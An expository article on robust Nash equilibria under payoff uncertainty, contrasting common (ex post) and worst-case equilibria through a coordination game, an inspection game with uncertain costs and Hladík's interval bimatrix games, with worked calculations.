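# Robust Nash equilibria under uncertainty about the game

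## What it means for an equilibrium to be robust

A robust Nash equilibrium is a solution for a game whose players do not know exactly which game they are playing. In a game, each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium, the central concept of game theory, is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Whether a player would gain depends on the payoffs, which real players often know only roughly. For example, a firm may have to set its price without knowing its rival's costs or next year's demand. Such players may know only that the true game belongs to a set of possible games, called the uncertainty set.

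An equilibrium can be robust to uncertainty about the game in two main senses. The strategies may form an equilibrium in every game in the set of possible games, or each player may choose the strategy whose lowest payoff across those games is highest. Equilibria of the second kind exist under mild conditions, but those of the first kind often do not exist, even when each game has an equilibrium of its own.

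### Games, best replies and Nash's theorem

In the simplest case, a game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. Payoffs measure how much a player values a result, and when results are uncertain, each player prefers the higher expected payoff. We call a complete specification of a game a model.

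Suppose two players each choose Left or Right. Each gets 2 if both choose Left, 1 if both choose Right, and 0 if their choices differ. A best reply is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In this game, each player's best reply is to match the other's choice. Both choosing Left is a Nash equilibrium because each strategy is a best reply to the other. Both choosing Right is also a Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if they both chose Left.

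These are pure strategies, which pick one action for certain. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the opponent plays Left with probability q, then Left earns 2q on average and Right earns 1 − q. These payoffs are equal when q = 1/3, which makes a player indifferent between the two actions and willing to mix them. Both players choosing Left with probability 1/3 is therefore a third equilibrium, with an average payoff of 2/3 to each.

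The calculation rests on the indifference condition, which requires that all the actions a player mixes between give the same expected payoff. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of its actions' payoffs, so if one action earned less than another, dropping it would raise the average. A player's equilibrium probabilities therefore depend on the *opponent's* payoffs, because they must keep the opponent indifferent. Even a small change in those payoffs can shift the probabilities. For example, changing the 2 to a 3 moves the probability of Left from 1/3 to 1/4. Pure equilibria are less sensitive to such changes. Both players choosing Left remains an equilibrium as long as meeting there gives each player a higher payoff than missing the other.

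Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. In his terms, one combination of strategies "counters" another when each strategy in it is a best reply to the other combination, and an equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. The equilibrium need not be unique, and the Left/Right game has three, with three different payoffs.

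### Probabilities over models, or only a set of them

Nash's theorem takes the model as given. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, set out to drop that assumption. Players may not know what physical outcome their strategies will produce, how they or others value the outcomes, or which strategies are available to whom. Harsanyi reduced all three kinds of ignorance to ignorance about payoffs. For example, if one side in a battle does not know whether the enemy has a weapon, the analyst can treat the weapon as always available and assign the enemy a very low payoff for using it in the cases where the enemy lacks it. For one-shot games, we can therefore assume without loss of generality that the possible models share their players and actions and differ only in payoffs.

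Harsanyi thought that an infinite regress had held the subject back. Take two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. Firm 1's choice depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this hierarchy of beliefs with a single lottery. Before play begins, chance draws both firms' costs and information from a probability distribution that both firms know. Each firm then observes its own part of the draw and maximises its expected payoff. This turns uncertainty about the rules of the game into uncertainty about a chance move, which ordinary game theory could already handle.

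The effect is clearest when nobody has any private information, so that all players are ignorant of the same things. Harsanyi then averages the unknown parameters away. If the players share the probability p(m) that model m is true, player i's payoff from a strategy profile s (one strategy for each player) becomes

ūᵢ(s) = Σₘ p(m) uᵢ(s; m),

where uᵢ(s; m) is the expected payoff in model m. The many models collapse into one averaged model. Nash's theorem applies to it and an equilibrium exists.

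Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, distinguish risk, where probabilities are available, from ambiguity, where a decision maker cannot settle on one probability distribution or does not trust any single estimate. For example, a firm entering a new market may know that its costs will fall between 10 and 14 but have no sensible estimate of how likely 11 is. An uncertainty set, written U, contains the models that the players consider possible, without assigning probabilities to them.

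This assumption is weaker than Harsanyi's but not trivial, because the players must still agree on what belongs to U. In robust games, as *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (Loizou, 2015) describes them, it is also common knowledge that every player responds to the uncertainty by considering the worst case.

### The two main definitions

Let sᵢ be player i's strategy and s₋ᵢ everyone else's strategies. Let NE(m) be the set of Nash equilibria, pure or mixed, of model m. Suppose U is closed and bounded and payoffs vary continuously across it, so that every strategy has a worst model.

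A *common equilibrium* is a profile that belongs to NE(m) for every m in U, or in symbols s ∈ ⋂ₘ NE(m). Spelled out, the condition is

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ; m) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ; m) for every player i, every alternative strategy tᵢ and every model m in U.

A robust equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every model. Nash's theorem ensures that each model has an equilibrium, but not that all the models share one. If they share one, players can play it without any opinion about which model is true. A player who later learns the truth has no regret, meaning that no other strategy would have earned more in that model against what the others did.

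A *worst-case equilibrium* is a profile in which each player maximises the lowest expected payoff over U, given the others' strategies:

minₘ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ; m) ≥ minₘ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ; m) for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ.

In this formula, the model that gives the minimum on the left need not be the one that gives it on the right, because different strategies can have different worst models. Two players may also have different worst models, since each considers only his own payoff. Each player is cautious about the model but takes his opponents' strategies as given, as in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The minimum comes after the averaging over random choices, so a player evaluates a mixed strategy by its expected payoff in the model that is worst for the mixture as a whole.

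Crespi and colleagues put the definition compactly. Replace each player's payoff function with the worst-case payoff function

ρᵢ(s) = minₘ uᵢ(s; m),

and a worst-case equilibrium is simply a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. They also concede that the attitude behind it may look paranoid, since it amounts to assuming that nature picks the unknown parameters to spite the player. Their reply is that the size of the uncertainty set can express how cautious a player is. A player who mostly trusts the nominal model, the single model at the centre of the set, has a small set around it, and in the limit of full trust the worst case is just the nominal case. That is a reasonable reply as far as it goes. But it means that the choice of U now carries much of the weight that Harsanyi placed on probabilities.

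### How the definitions are related

Every common equilibrium is a worst-case equilibrium. To see this, let s be a common equilibrium and let tᵢ be any alternative for player i. In every model m,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ; m) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ; m) ≥ minₖ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ; k),

where k also runs over U. The left-hand side is at least as large as the number on the far right whichever model m we choose, so its own minimum over m is too. That is the condition for a worst-case equilibrium.

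A common equilibrium is also an equilibrium under any probabilities on U. Multiplying the first inequality by p(m) and summing over the models shows that sᵢ does at least as well as tᵢ on average. This holds even if the players disagree about how likely the models are, which is the main attraction of common equilibria.

A much weaker requirement is that a profile be *undominated across models*, meaning that no player has a deviation that is strictly better in every model of U. Any Nash equilibrium of any one model meets this requirement, because no deviation is better in that model. By Nash's theorem, such profiles always exist in finite games, and there are usually a great many. Worst-case equilibria also meet the requirement. If some deviation were better in every model, it would be better in the model where the deviation does worst, so it would raise the player's guaranteed payoff.

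The test is weak. When U is finite, a profile passes if and only if each player can find *some* probabilities over U that make his strategy a best reply. If a player has a deviation that gains in every model, it gains under any probabilities, so no probabilities make his strategy a best reply. For the converse, suppose no deviation by player i gains in every model. Imagine a two-person game in which player i chooses a deviation, an adversary chooses a model, and the adversary pays player i the deviation's gain in that model. Player i cannot guarantee himself a positive payoff, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the adversary has a random choice of model against which no deviation gains on average. The probabilities in that choice make player i's strategy a best reply.

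So every worst-case equilibrium is also an equilibrium among players who maximise expected payoffs, provided they can hold different probabilities. Harsanyi mostly insisted on a shared distribution. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* calls a game "inconsistent" when the players' beliefs cannot all be derived from a single distribution. Some worst-case equilibria can be supported only by inconsistent beliefs, as a small example will show.

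### Left or Right

In the earlier example of two players choosing Left or Right, suppose U contains two models. In model one, each player gets 2 if they match on Left and 1 if they match on Right. In model two, these payoffs are reversed. In both models, each player gets 0 if they don't match.

Both players choosing Left is a common equilibrium. A player who deviates gets 0 instead of 2 in model one and 0 instead of 1 in model two. By the same reasoning, both choosing Right is a common equilibrium. The players do not know which meeting place is better, but they know that meeting is better than not meeting, which is enough to make both outcomes equilibria.

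The mixed equilibrium, by contrast, differs between the two models. In model one it puts probability q = 1/3 on Left, as before. In model two the indifference condition is q = 2(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3. No single mixture satisfies both conditions, so the models have no mixed equilibrium in common. Placing probability p on model one restores a mixed equilibrium. The expected payoff is then (1 + p)q from Left and (2 − p)(1 − q) from Right, and these are equal when q = (2 − p)/3. The mixture therefore changes whenever the players' estimate of p does, while the two pure equilibria stay the same.

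Now suppose both players choose Left with probability 1/2. This is not an equilibrium in either model. Against such an opponent, Left earns 1 and Right earns 1/2 in model one, so a player should choose Left for certain. These payoffs are reversed in model two, so a player should choose Right for certain. But both players choosing Left with probability 1/2 is a worst-case equilibrium. If a player chooses Left with probability x, the guaranteed payoff is 1/2 plus half of whichever is smaller, x or 1 − x. This is highest at x = 1/2, where the player earns 3/4 in both models, while choosing either action for certain guarantees only 1/2.

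The player is mixing to hedge. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a player gains nothing by mixing, since each action in the mix would do equally well alone. Under the worst-case standard, mixing can be strictly better than every pure strategy, because it protects the player against both models at once. But the player may regret hedging once the true model is known. In model one, the player gets 3/4 but could have had 1, a regret of 1/4.

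This game has other worst-case equilibria besides half and half. If the opponent chooses Left with a probability q between 1/3 and 2/3, choosing Left with probability 1 − q is a worst-case best reply. Every pair of probabilities in that range that adds up to one is therefore a worst-case equilibrium. The table applies the definitions to selected profiles.

| Chance of Left (player 1, player 2) | Equilibrium of model one | Equilibrium of model two | Worst-case equilibrium | Equilibrium for some shared p | Undominated across models |
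|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes, any p | yes |
| 1/3, 1/3 | yes | no | yes | yes, p = 1 | yes |
| 1/2, 1/2 | no | no | yes | yes, p = 1/2 | yes |
| 0.4, 0.6 | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 0.4, 0.4 | no | no | no | yes, p = 0.8 | yes |
| 1, 0 | no | no | no | no | no |

The fourth and fifth rows show that neither worst-case equilibrium nor equilibrium under a shared distribution implies the other. In the fourth row, player 1 chooses Left with probability 0.4 and player 2 with probability 0.6, and each maximizes their guaranteed payoff given the other's choice. But for these choices to maximize expected payoffs, player 1 would have to give model one a probability of 0.2 and player 2 would have to give it 0.8, so no shared estimate supports them. In the fifth row, both choose Left with probability 0.4. A shared estimate of 0.8 supports this profile, but a worst-case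 player would move to 0.6 and raise the guaranteed payoff from 0.68 to 0.72.

The work can't be shortened in this game by replacing every payoff with its lowest possible value and solving the resulting table. The lowest value of each match is 1, but the two matches are never both worth 1 in the same model. As a result, half and half is worth only 1/2 in the table, when its true guarantee is 3/4, and the equilibrium at 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't appear.

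Robustness also does not determine which equilibrium the players should choose. Two common equilibria remain here, each guaranteeing both players at least 1, and the definitions favour neither. In other games, where all the equilibria of the individual models are mixed, the indifference conditions can differ between models and leave no common equilibrium.

### Origins and names

Judging a strategy by its worst possible outcome is an older idea than Nash equilibrium. It underlies the theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and each player guards against the opponent by choosing the mixed strategy with the best guaranteed expectation. Nash observed that for these games the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the "main theorem" in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on game theory. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave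 axioms for using the maximin rule under ambiguity, where a decision maker maximises the minimum expected payoff over a set of probability distributions.

The idea of a common equilibrium came from economics. Crespi and colleagues trace it to Holmstrom and Myerson's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983), where it is called "uniform incentive compatibility". They credit Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean with first applying it to auctions, in 1985. Economists now usually call it ex post equilibrium, because the strategies remain best replies once the facts are known. In other literatures it is called a strong or ideal equilibrium.

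In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas applied the worst-case definition to games with uncertain payoffs. They called it robust-optimization equilibrium because they took it from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics used to find decisions with the best guaranteed result over a set of possible data. In Loizou's thesis, players know a set of probability distributions, which is less than the single distribution they know in Harsanyi's games but more than the set of models without probabilities they know in Aghassi and Bertsimas's. Under suitable assumptions, ordinary, Bayesian and robust games are all special cases of Loizou's model.

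The phrase "robust Nash equilibrium" has no settled meaning. *Finding Robust Nash equilibria* (Perchet, 2020) uses it for the worst-case kind. So does *Robust Nash Equilibria and Second-Order Cone Complementarity Problems* (Fukushima, Hayashi and Yamashita), but its players are also unsure of their opponents' strategies. Economists who design auctions and other mechanisms value the ex post kind because they consider it very robust. *A note on robust Nash equilibria with uncertainties* (Perchet, 2014) gives a single definition that covers several concepts their inventors had labelled robust, ambiguous or partially specified. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), a "strategically robust" equilibrium protects each player against opponents who stray from their equilibrium strategies, rather than against uncertainty about the game.

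## The inspection game with uncertain costs

In the Left/Right game, players who did not know the true model could fall back on pure equilibria, but inspection games offer no such fallback. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes them as models of an inspector who verifies whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The subject began with disarmament problems in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In the simplest of these games, both sides need to be unpredictable. If the inspector never checks, the other party is tempted to cheat, but always checking wastes money when that party complies. The equilibrium is therefore mixed and changes with the payoffs.

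### The game and its equilibrium

Aghassi and Bertsimas used a workplace version of the inspection game as an example of a game with uncertain payoffs. An employee works or shirks, and an employer inspects or does not. The employer pays a wage w unless an inspection catches the employee shirking. Working costs the employee g in effort and produces output worth v to the employer. An inspection costs the employer h. Both g and h are positive and smaller than w. The table gives both players' payoffs for each combination of actions.

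| What happens | Employee's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The employee shirks and is caught | 0 | −h |
| The employee shirks and nobody checks | w | −w |
| The employee works and the employer inspects | w − g | v − w − h |
| The employee works and nobody checks | w − g | v − w |

No pair of pure actions is an equilibrium. If the employee shirks, the employer should inspect. But then the employee should work, so the employer should stop inspecting, and the employee should go back to shirking. Each player also has a single best reply to each of the other's pure actions, so both must mix in equilibrium.

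Let x be the probability that the employee shirks and y the probability that the employer inspects. Shirking earns the employee w(1 − y) on average, because he keeps the wage only if the employer does not inspect. Working earns him w − g for certain, so he is indifferent when y = g/w. An inspection costs the employer h and saves the wage if the employee is shirking, so inspecting earns xw − h more on average than not inspecting. The employer is indifferent when x = h/w. In the only equilibrium, the employee shirks with probability h/w and the employer inspects with probability g/w.

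As in the Left/Right game, each player's mixture depends on the other player's payoffs. A higher g makes shirking more tempting at any inspection rate, but in equilibrium it raises the inspection rate and leaves the shirking rate unchanged.

### No profile fits every model

Suppose the wage is 10, and the players know only that g lies between 2 and 4 and h between 1 and 3. Across the models in U, the equilibrium shirking rate then ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and the inspection rate from 0.2 to 0.4. In equilibrium, the shirking and inspection rates are 0.1 and 0.2 if g = 2 and h = 1, but 0.3 and 0.4 if g = 4 and h = 3. Since each model has only one equilibrium, the models have no common equilibrium.

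Uncertainty about one cost is enough to rule out an equilibrium that holds in every model. Suppose both players know that h = 2 and only g is in doubt. The equilibrium shirking rate is then 0.2 in every model, but the equilibrium inspection rate is 0.2 if g = 2 and 0.4 if g = 4. If the employer inspects at a rate of 0.3, shirking earns the employee 7 on average, while working earns 8 if g = 2 and 6 if g = 4. He should therefore always work if g = 2 and always shirk if g = 4. If only h is in doubt, the same problem arises for the shirking rate.

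Measuring the costs more precisely does not solve the problem, because any two values of g give different equilibria, however close they are. If g lies between 2.99 and 3.01, the employer must inspect at a rate of 0.299 for the lowest value and 0.301 for the highest, and cannot do both. More precise measurement does reduce what the employee can gain by switching, which is at most 0.01 if the employer inspects at a rate of 0.3. The same kind of argument extends to larger payoff tables when the players know only an interval for each entry.

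It does not help if, before choosing, the employee learns g, his cost of working, and the employer learns h, the cost of inspecting, because each player needs to know the other's cost. To be in equilibrium whatever the costs, the employee would have to shirk with probability h/w without knowing h, and the employer would have to inspect with probability g/w without knowing g.

### Only payoff differences matter

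Uncertainty about v, the value of the output, does not affect the equilibrium. The employee's payoff does not contain v. The employer receives v whenever the employee works, whether or not he inspects, so v cancels when he compares his two actions: (v − w − h) − (v − w) = −h. If the players know both costs but not whether v is 16 or 24, the two models have the same equilibrium, which is therefore a common equilibrium.

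The reason is general. Whether a player wants to switch depends only on the difference between what two of his strategies earn against the same opponents. Suppose the payoffs in every model m have the form

uᵢ(s; m) = cᵢ(m) uᵢ(s) + kᵢ(s₋ᵢ; m), with cᵢ(m) > 0.

Here uᵢ(s) is a payoff function that does not vary with the model, cᵢ(m) is a change of scale, and kᵢ is a bonus or penalty that may depend on the model and on the others' strategies but not on player i's own. Player i's gain from switching to tᵢ is then

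cᵢ(m) [uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)],

which has the same sign in every model. All the models therefore have the same equilibria, and each of those is a common equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call two games strategically equivalent when they differ only by additions like kᵢ. In the inspection game, the employer's uncertain addition is v if the employee works and nothing if he shirks. Uncertainty about scale is just as harmless. If inflation multiplies w, g, h and v by the same unknown factor, the ratios g/w and h/w stay where they were.

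Of course, v still affects how well the employer does. His equilibrium payoff is v(1 − h/w) − w, which at h = 2 is 2.8 if v = 16 and 9.2 if v = 24. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) makes a related point about efficiency. Two games can differ only in such "nonstrategic" terms and have the same equilibria, yet all the equilibria may be Pareto optimal in one game and not in the other. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody.)

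Whether uncertainty about v is harmless also depends on which actions the employer has. Suppose he could close the business instead, for a payoff of 0. At h = 2, he would rather stay open only if v is above 12.5. If v might lie on either side of 12.5, it affects his choice between closing and staying open, and uncertainty about it can upset the equilibrium.

Common equilibria can survive uncertainty about payoff differences. The pure equilibria of the Left/Right game did, because they remain equilibria as long as the signs of the differences stay the same. A mixed equilibrium, however, requires certain differences to be exactly zero.

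### A shared signal does not help

The players might do better with a mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of recommendations from a probability distribution that both players know and tells each player only his own. Neither player gains by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the draws are independent, but many games have others. In the Left/Right game, for example, the mediator could toss a coin and send both players Left or both players Right. Allowing such signals gives us more candidates for a profile that works in every model.

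The inspection game has no extra candidates. Let SI be the probability that the mediator tells the employee to shirk and the employer to inspect, and define SN, WI and WN in the same way, with W for work and N for no inspection. An employee told to shirk gains g by obeying if there is no inspection and loses w − g if there is one. The four possible recommendations give four conditions:

- Told to shirk: g·SN ≥ (w − g)·SI
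- Told to inspect: (w − h)·SI ≥ h·WI
- Told to work: (w − g)·WI ≥ g·WN
- Told not to inspect: h·WN ≥ (w − h)·SN

If any of the four probabilities were zero, the conditions would force the others to zero one after another, which is impossible because they add up to one. So all four are positive. The product of the left-hand sides equals the product of the right-hand sides, so none of the inequalities can be strict. The conditions for shirking and working then give SI/SN = WI/WN = g/(w − g), so the employer inspects with probability g/w whatever the mediator tells the employee. By the same reasoning, the employee shirks with probability h/w whatever the mediator tells the employer. The recommendations are therefore independent and reproduce the Nash equilibrium.

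Peeters and Potters (1999), in *On the Structure of the Set of Correlated Equilibria*, prove more generally that a game with two players and two actions each can have a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium only if it has at least two pure Nash equilibria. The Left/Right game meets this condition, but the inspection game does not. Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, divides games of this size without dominant strategies the same way. Competitive games have a single correlated equilibrium, while coordination and anticoordination games have many.

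A stronger mediator does not help either. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) considers players who must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear any recommendation. Deciding in advance usually allows more outcomes, because a player can no longer disobey selectively, but it makes no difference when each player has only two actions. A player who would gain by disobeying one of the recommendations gains just as much by ignoring the mediator and always playing the other action.

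So each model has exactly one correlated equilibrium, and it differs from model to model. *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (2009) proves that games with a unique correlated equilibrium form an open set, which means that a small enough change in payoffs cannot create a second one. Uniqueness is therefore robust here, but the equilibrium itself is not. A mediator who knew the true costs could recommend each model's own equilibrium, and obeying would then be a best reply in every model, but the mediator would be supplying information that the players lack.

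### How worst-case players behave

Suppose each player maximises his lowest expected payoff over U. A higher g never helps the employee and a higher h never helps the employer, so the employee assumes g = 4 and the employer assumes h = 3. Because only these maximum costs matter, the possible costs need not form an interval. The result is an ordinary inspection game with those two costs, and in its only equilibrium the employee shirks with probability 0.3 and the employer inspects with probability 0.4. Worst-case equilibria exist much more generally, but they are rarely this easy to find.

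Each player's caution changes the other's behaviour. At the nominal costs, g = 3 and h = 2, the employee would shirk with probability 0.2 and the employer would inspect with probability 0.3. An employer who fears expensive inspections needs a higher chance of shirking to justify inspecting, so the employee shirks more often in equilibrium. An employee who fears hard work needs a higher chance of inspection to be deterred from shirking, so the employer inspects more often.

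Extra information about probabilities can remove this effect. In Loizou's distributionally robust version, for example, the players may know the average costs. If risk-neutral players know that g averages 3 and h averages 2, every distribution with those averages gives them the same expected payoffs, because the costs enter those payoffs linearly. The equilibrium probabilities then return to 0.2 and 0.3.

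Uncertainty about v is still harmless if v can vary independently of the costs, because the employer then assumes the lowest v, which does not affect his choice between inspecting and not inspecting. But it matters if v and h move together. Suppose the work is either simple, with v = 16 and h = 1, or complex, with v = 24 and h = 3. Simple work is then the employer's worst case at any moderate shirking rate, because the lost output outweighs the cheaper inspections. He therefore chooses as if h = 1, and the employee shirks with probability 0.1 in the only worst-case equilibrium. So a term like v, which cancels when he compares his two actions within one model, can still determine which model is worst. Hargreaves Heap and Seven find something similar for players who guard against their opponents rather than against uncertainty. In one of their games, adding terms that cancel in this way raises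 the payoff a player can guarantee from 28 to 29 but does not change the only Nash equilibrium.

Cautious players can have regrets when the costs turn out to be favourable. Suppose the employee shirks with probability 0.3 and the employer inspects with probability 0.4, but in fact g = 2 and h = 1. Working would have earned the employee 8 and shirking 6, so his mixed strategy earned 7.4 on average, a regret of 0.6. Inspecting would have cost the employer 1 and saved him 3 on average, a net gain of 2. He passed up this gain with probability 0.6, so his regret is 1.2. The table compares these regrets with those of players who ignore the uncertainty and play the nominal equilibrium.

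| True costs | Regret at 0.3 and 0.4, worst-case (employee, employer) | Regret at 0.2 and 0.3, nominal (employee, employer) |
|---|---|---|
| g = 2, h = 1 | 0.6, 1.2 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| g = 3, h = 2 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0 |
| g = 4, h = 3 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.3 |

The employee's largest regret is a little lower in the worst-case equilibrium, but the employer's is much higher. With v = 20, the worst-case equilibrium guarantees the employee 6 and the employer 4, less than the 6.2 and 5.7 that the nominal profile guarantees them. But the players cannot stay at the nominal profile if both are cautious, because an employee who faces an inspection rate of 0.3 and fears g = 4 would rather always shirk.

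The mixing is also odd, because each player passes up a pure strategy that is never worse against the other's mix and usually better. Against an inspection rate of 0.4, working is at least as good as shirking in every model, and strictly better in every model with g below 4, so the employee could work for certain and keep the same guarantee. Likewise, the employer could inspect for certain against a shirking rate of 0.3. Neither gains from switching under the worst-case standard, which ignores how a strategy performs outside its worst model. But if the employee worked for certain, the employer would have no reason to inspect.

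## Payoff tables known only up to intervals

The inspection game has no common equilibrium because no single inspection rate keeps the employee indifferent at two different costs. A similar problem arises in any two-player game whose payoffs the players know only to within an interval. In *Interval valued bimatrix games*, Hladík (2010) worked out when such a game has an equilibrium common to every payoff table within the intervals, which he calls a strong equilibrium.

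Player 1 chooses row i, player 2 chooses column j, and they receive payoffs aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ respectively. They know only the lowest and highest possible values of each payoff, which we write min aᵢⱼ and max aᵢⱼ for player 1, and similarly for player 2. U contains every pair of payoff tables whose entries lie within these limits, so any entry can change while the others stay the same.

In one of Hladík's examples, we can think of the players as partners who each cooperate or cheat. The table gives player 1's payoff first. The players know only that t₁ and t₂ each lie between 4 and 6.

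| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, t₂ |
| Player 1 cheats | t₁, 0 | 1, 1 |

If t₁ and t₂ are both 4, the game has three equilibria: both players cooperate and get 5, both cheat and get 1, or each tosses a fair coin and gets 2.5 on average. If t₁ and t₂ are both 6, cheating is better whatever the other player does, so both cheat and get 1. Hladík uses the example to show that higher payoffs in the table can leave both players worse off. Cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if t₁ or t₂ is above 5, and the coin toss is no longer one if either differs from 4. Both cheating is an equilibrium in every model, because a player who cooperates against a cheat gets 0 instead of 1, so the only equilibrium common to all the models is the worst of the three for both players.

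### Why common equilibria are usually pure

Hladík first proves that a player cannot mix in a common equilibrium if all of his own payoffs are uncertain. Suppose player 1 mixes rows 1 and 2, and let j be a column that player 2 plays with probability q > 0. The two rows must give player 1 the same expected payoff in every model. But if a₁ⱼ changes by a small amount ε within its interval and nothing else changes, row 1's expected payoff changes by qε while row 2's stays the same, so the two payoffs cannot be equal in both models. Player 1's strategy must therefore be pure. The same argument applies to player 2, so if every entry of both tables is uncertain, every common equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies.

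As in the inspection game, measuring the payoffs more precisely does not help, because the proof works however narrow the intervals are. The proof also works if only one of player 1's payoffs is uncertain, provided it lies in one of the rows he mixes between and in a column that player 2 plays with positive probability. A player can therefore mix in a common equilibrium only if he knows the exact value of every payoff he might receive there, and his expected payoff is then the same in every model.

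### A test for pure equilibria

It remains to check the pure profiles. Hladík proves that row i and column j form a common equilibrium if and only if

min aᵢⱼ ≥ max aₖⱼ for every other row k, and min bᵢⱼ ≥ max bᵢₖ for every other column k.

In words, the lowest payoff of the chosen action must be at least the highest payoff of every alternative. If this holds, then aᵢⱼ ≥ min aᵢⱼ ≥ max aₖⱼ ≥ aₖⱼ in any model, so player 1 cannot gain by switching rows. A mixed deviation cannot gain either, because it earns an average of the rows' payoffs. Conversely, if the first condition fails for some row k, player 1 gains by switching to row k in the model where aᵢⱼ takes its lowest value and aₖⱼ its highest, so the profile is not a common equilibrium. The argument for player 2 is the same.

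The test is fast, taking a number of steps proportional to rc for a table with r rows and c columns. For each column, a computer finds the two largest values of max aₖⱼ, and for each row, the two largest values of max bᵢₖ. It then compares each candidate only with these values. It needs two because the largest may belong to the candidate itself.

The "only if" part depends on the entries varying independently. In the inspection game, suppose the employee works, an inspection costs 2, the wage is 10, and the value of the output lies between 16 and 24. The employer then gets between 4 and 12 if he inspects and between 6 and 14 if he does not. Not inspecting fails the interval test, because 6 is less than 12. But the value of the output cancels, as before, so not inspecting is better by exactly 2 in every model, which cannot be seen from the intervals alone.

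### When some payoffs are certain

Hladík gives a system of linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1, for common equilibria in which at least one player mixes. The unknowns are the two players' probabilities, their expected payoffs α and β, and a 0-or-1 variable for each action that indicates whether the action may go unused. When both players mix, the conditions for player 1 are that no row earns more than α in any model and that every row he uses earns exactly α in every model. With two further 0-or-1 variables, the system also covers pure strategies, so a single test decides whether the game has any common equilibrium. Solving mixed-integer systems like this can take time that grows exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables, so in large games this test may be much slower than the one for pure profiles.

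Hladík's main example is a symmetric game with three actions. The table gives a player's payoff for his own action (row) against the opponent's (column).

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 21 to 24 | 21 |
| Second | 49 to 52 | 35 to 38 | 14 to 17 |
| Third | 7 | 77 to 80 | 35 |

Both players choosing the third action is a common equilibrium, because each player gets 35, which is more than both 21 and 17. No other pure profile passes the test.

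The game also has a mixed common equilibrium, in which both players choose the first action with probability 2/7 and the third with probability 5/7. Against this mixture, the first action earns (2/7)·42 + (5/7)·21 = 27, and the third earns (2/7)·7 + (5/7)·35 = 27. These four payoffs are certain, so both players are indifferent between the two actions in every model. The second action's payoffs are uncertain, but it earns at least (2/7)·49 + (5/7)·14 = 24 and at most (2/7)·52 + (5/7)·17 = 27, so it never earns more than the mixture. If either upper limit, 52 or 17, were any higher, the mixture would no longer be an equilibrium in every model.

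Hladík also computed every equilibrium of every model in this game. In all but the pure equilibrium, both players mix, choosing the second action at most about 10% of the time. The payoffs range from 27 to 29.1. Some models therefore have equilibria that others lack, but these are all close to the pure equilibrium that every model shares.

### Mixtures of models and margins of error

We need not check all of the infinitely many models in U. An equilibrium common to finitely many models is also an equilibrium of every mixture of them, that is, every model whose payoffs are weighted averages of theirs. The weights can differ between players. As with the probabilities considered earlier, this holds because the equilibrium conditions are linear in the payoffs.

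A corner model of an interval game has each uncertain payoff at one end of its interval. A 2 by 2 game with eight uncertain payoffs has 256 corner models. Every model in U is a weighted average of the corner models, so a profile that is an equilibrium in all of them is an equilibrium in every model in U.

The mixture must average the payoffs, however, not a parameter that determines them. Suppose one action always pays 0.1 and another pays θ(1 − θ), where θ is unknown. The first action is better at θ = 0 and θ = 1, but at their average, θ = 1/2, the second is better because it pays 0.25.

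Pure equilibria also have a margin of error. If every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by at least d, the profile remains an equilibrium as long as no payoff is off by more than d/2. The chosen action's payoff can then fall by at most d/2 and the alternative's can rise by at most d/2, so the alternative can at most tie. The bound cannot be improved, because with slightly larger errors the alternative with the smallest gap could become better than the chosen action. In Hladík's three-action game, the mixed equilibrium has no such margin, but the third action beats the best alternative by at least 35 − 21 = 14, so we could widen every interval by 7 in both directions without upsetting the pure equilibrium.

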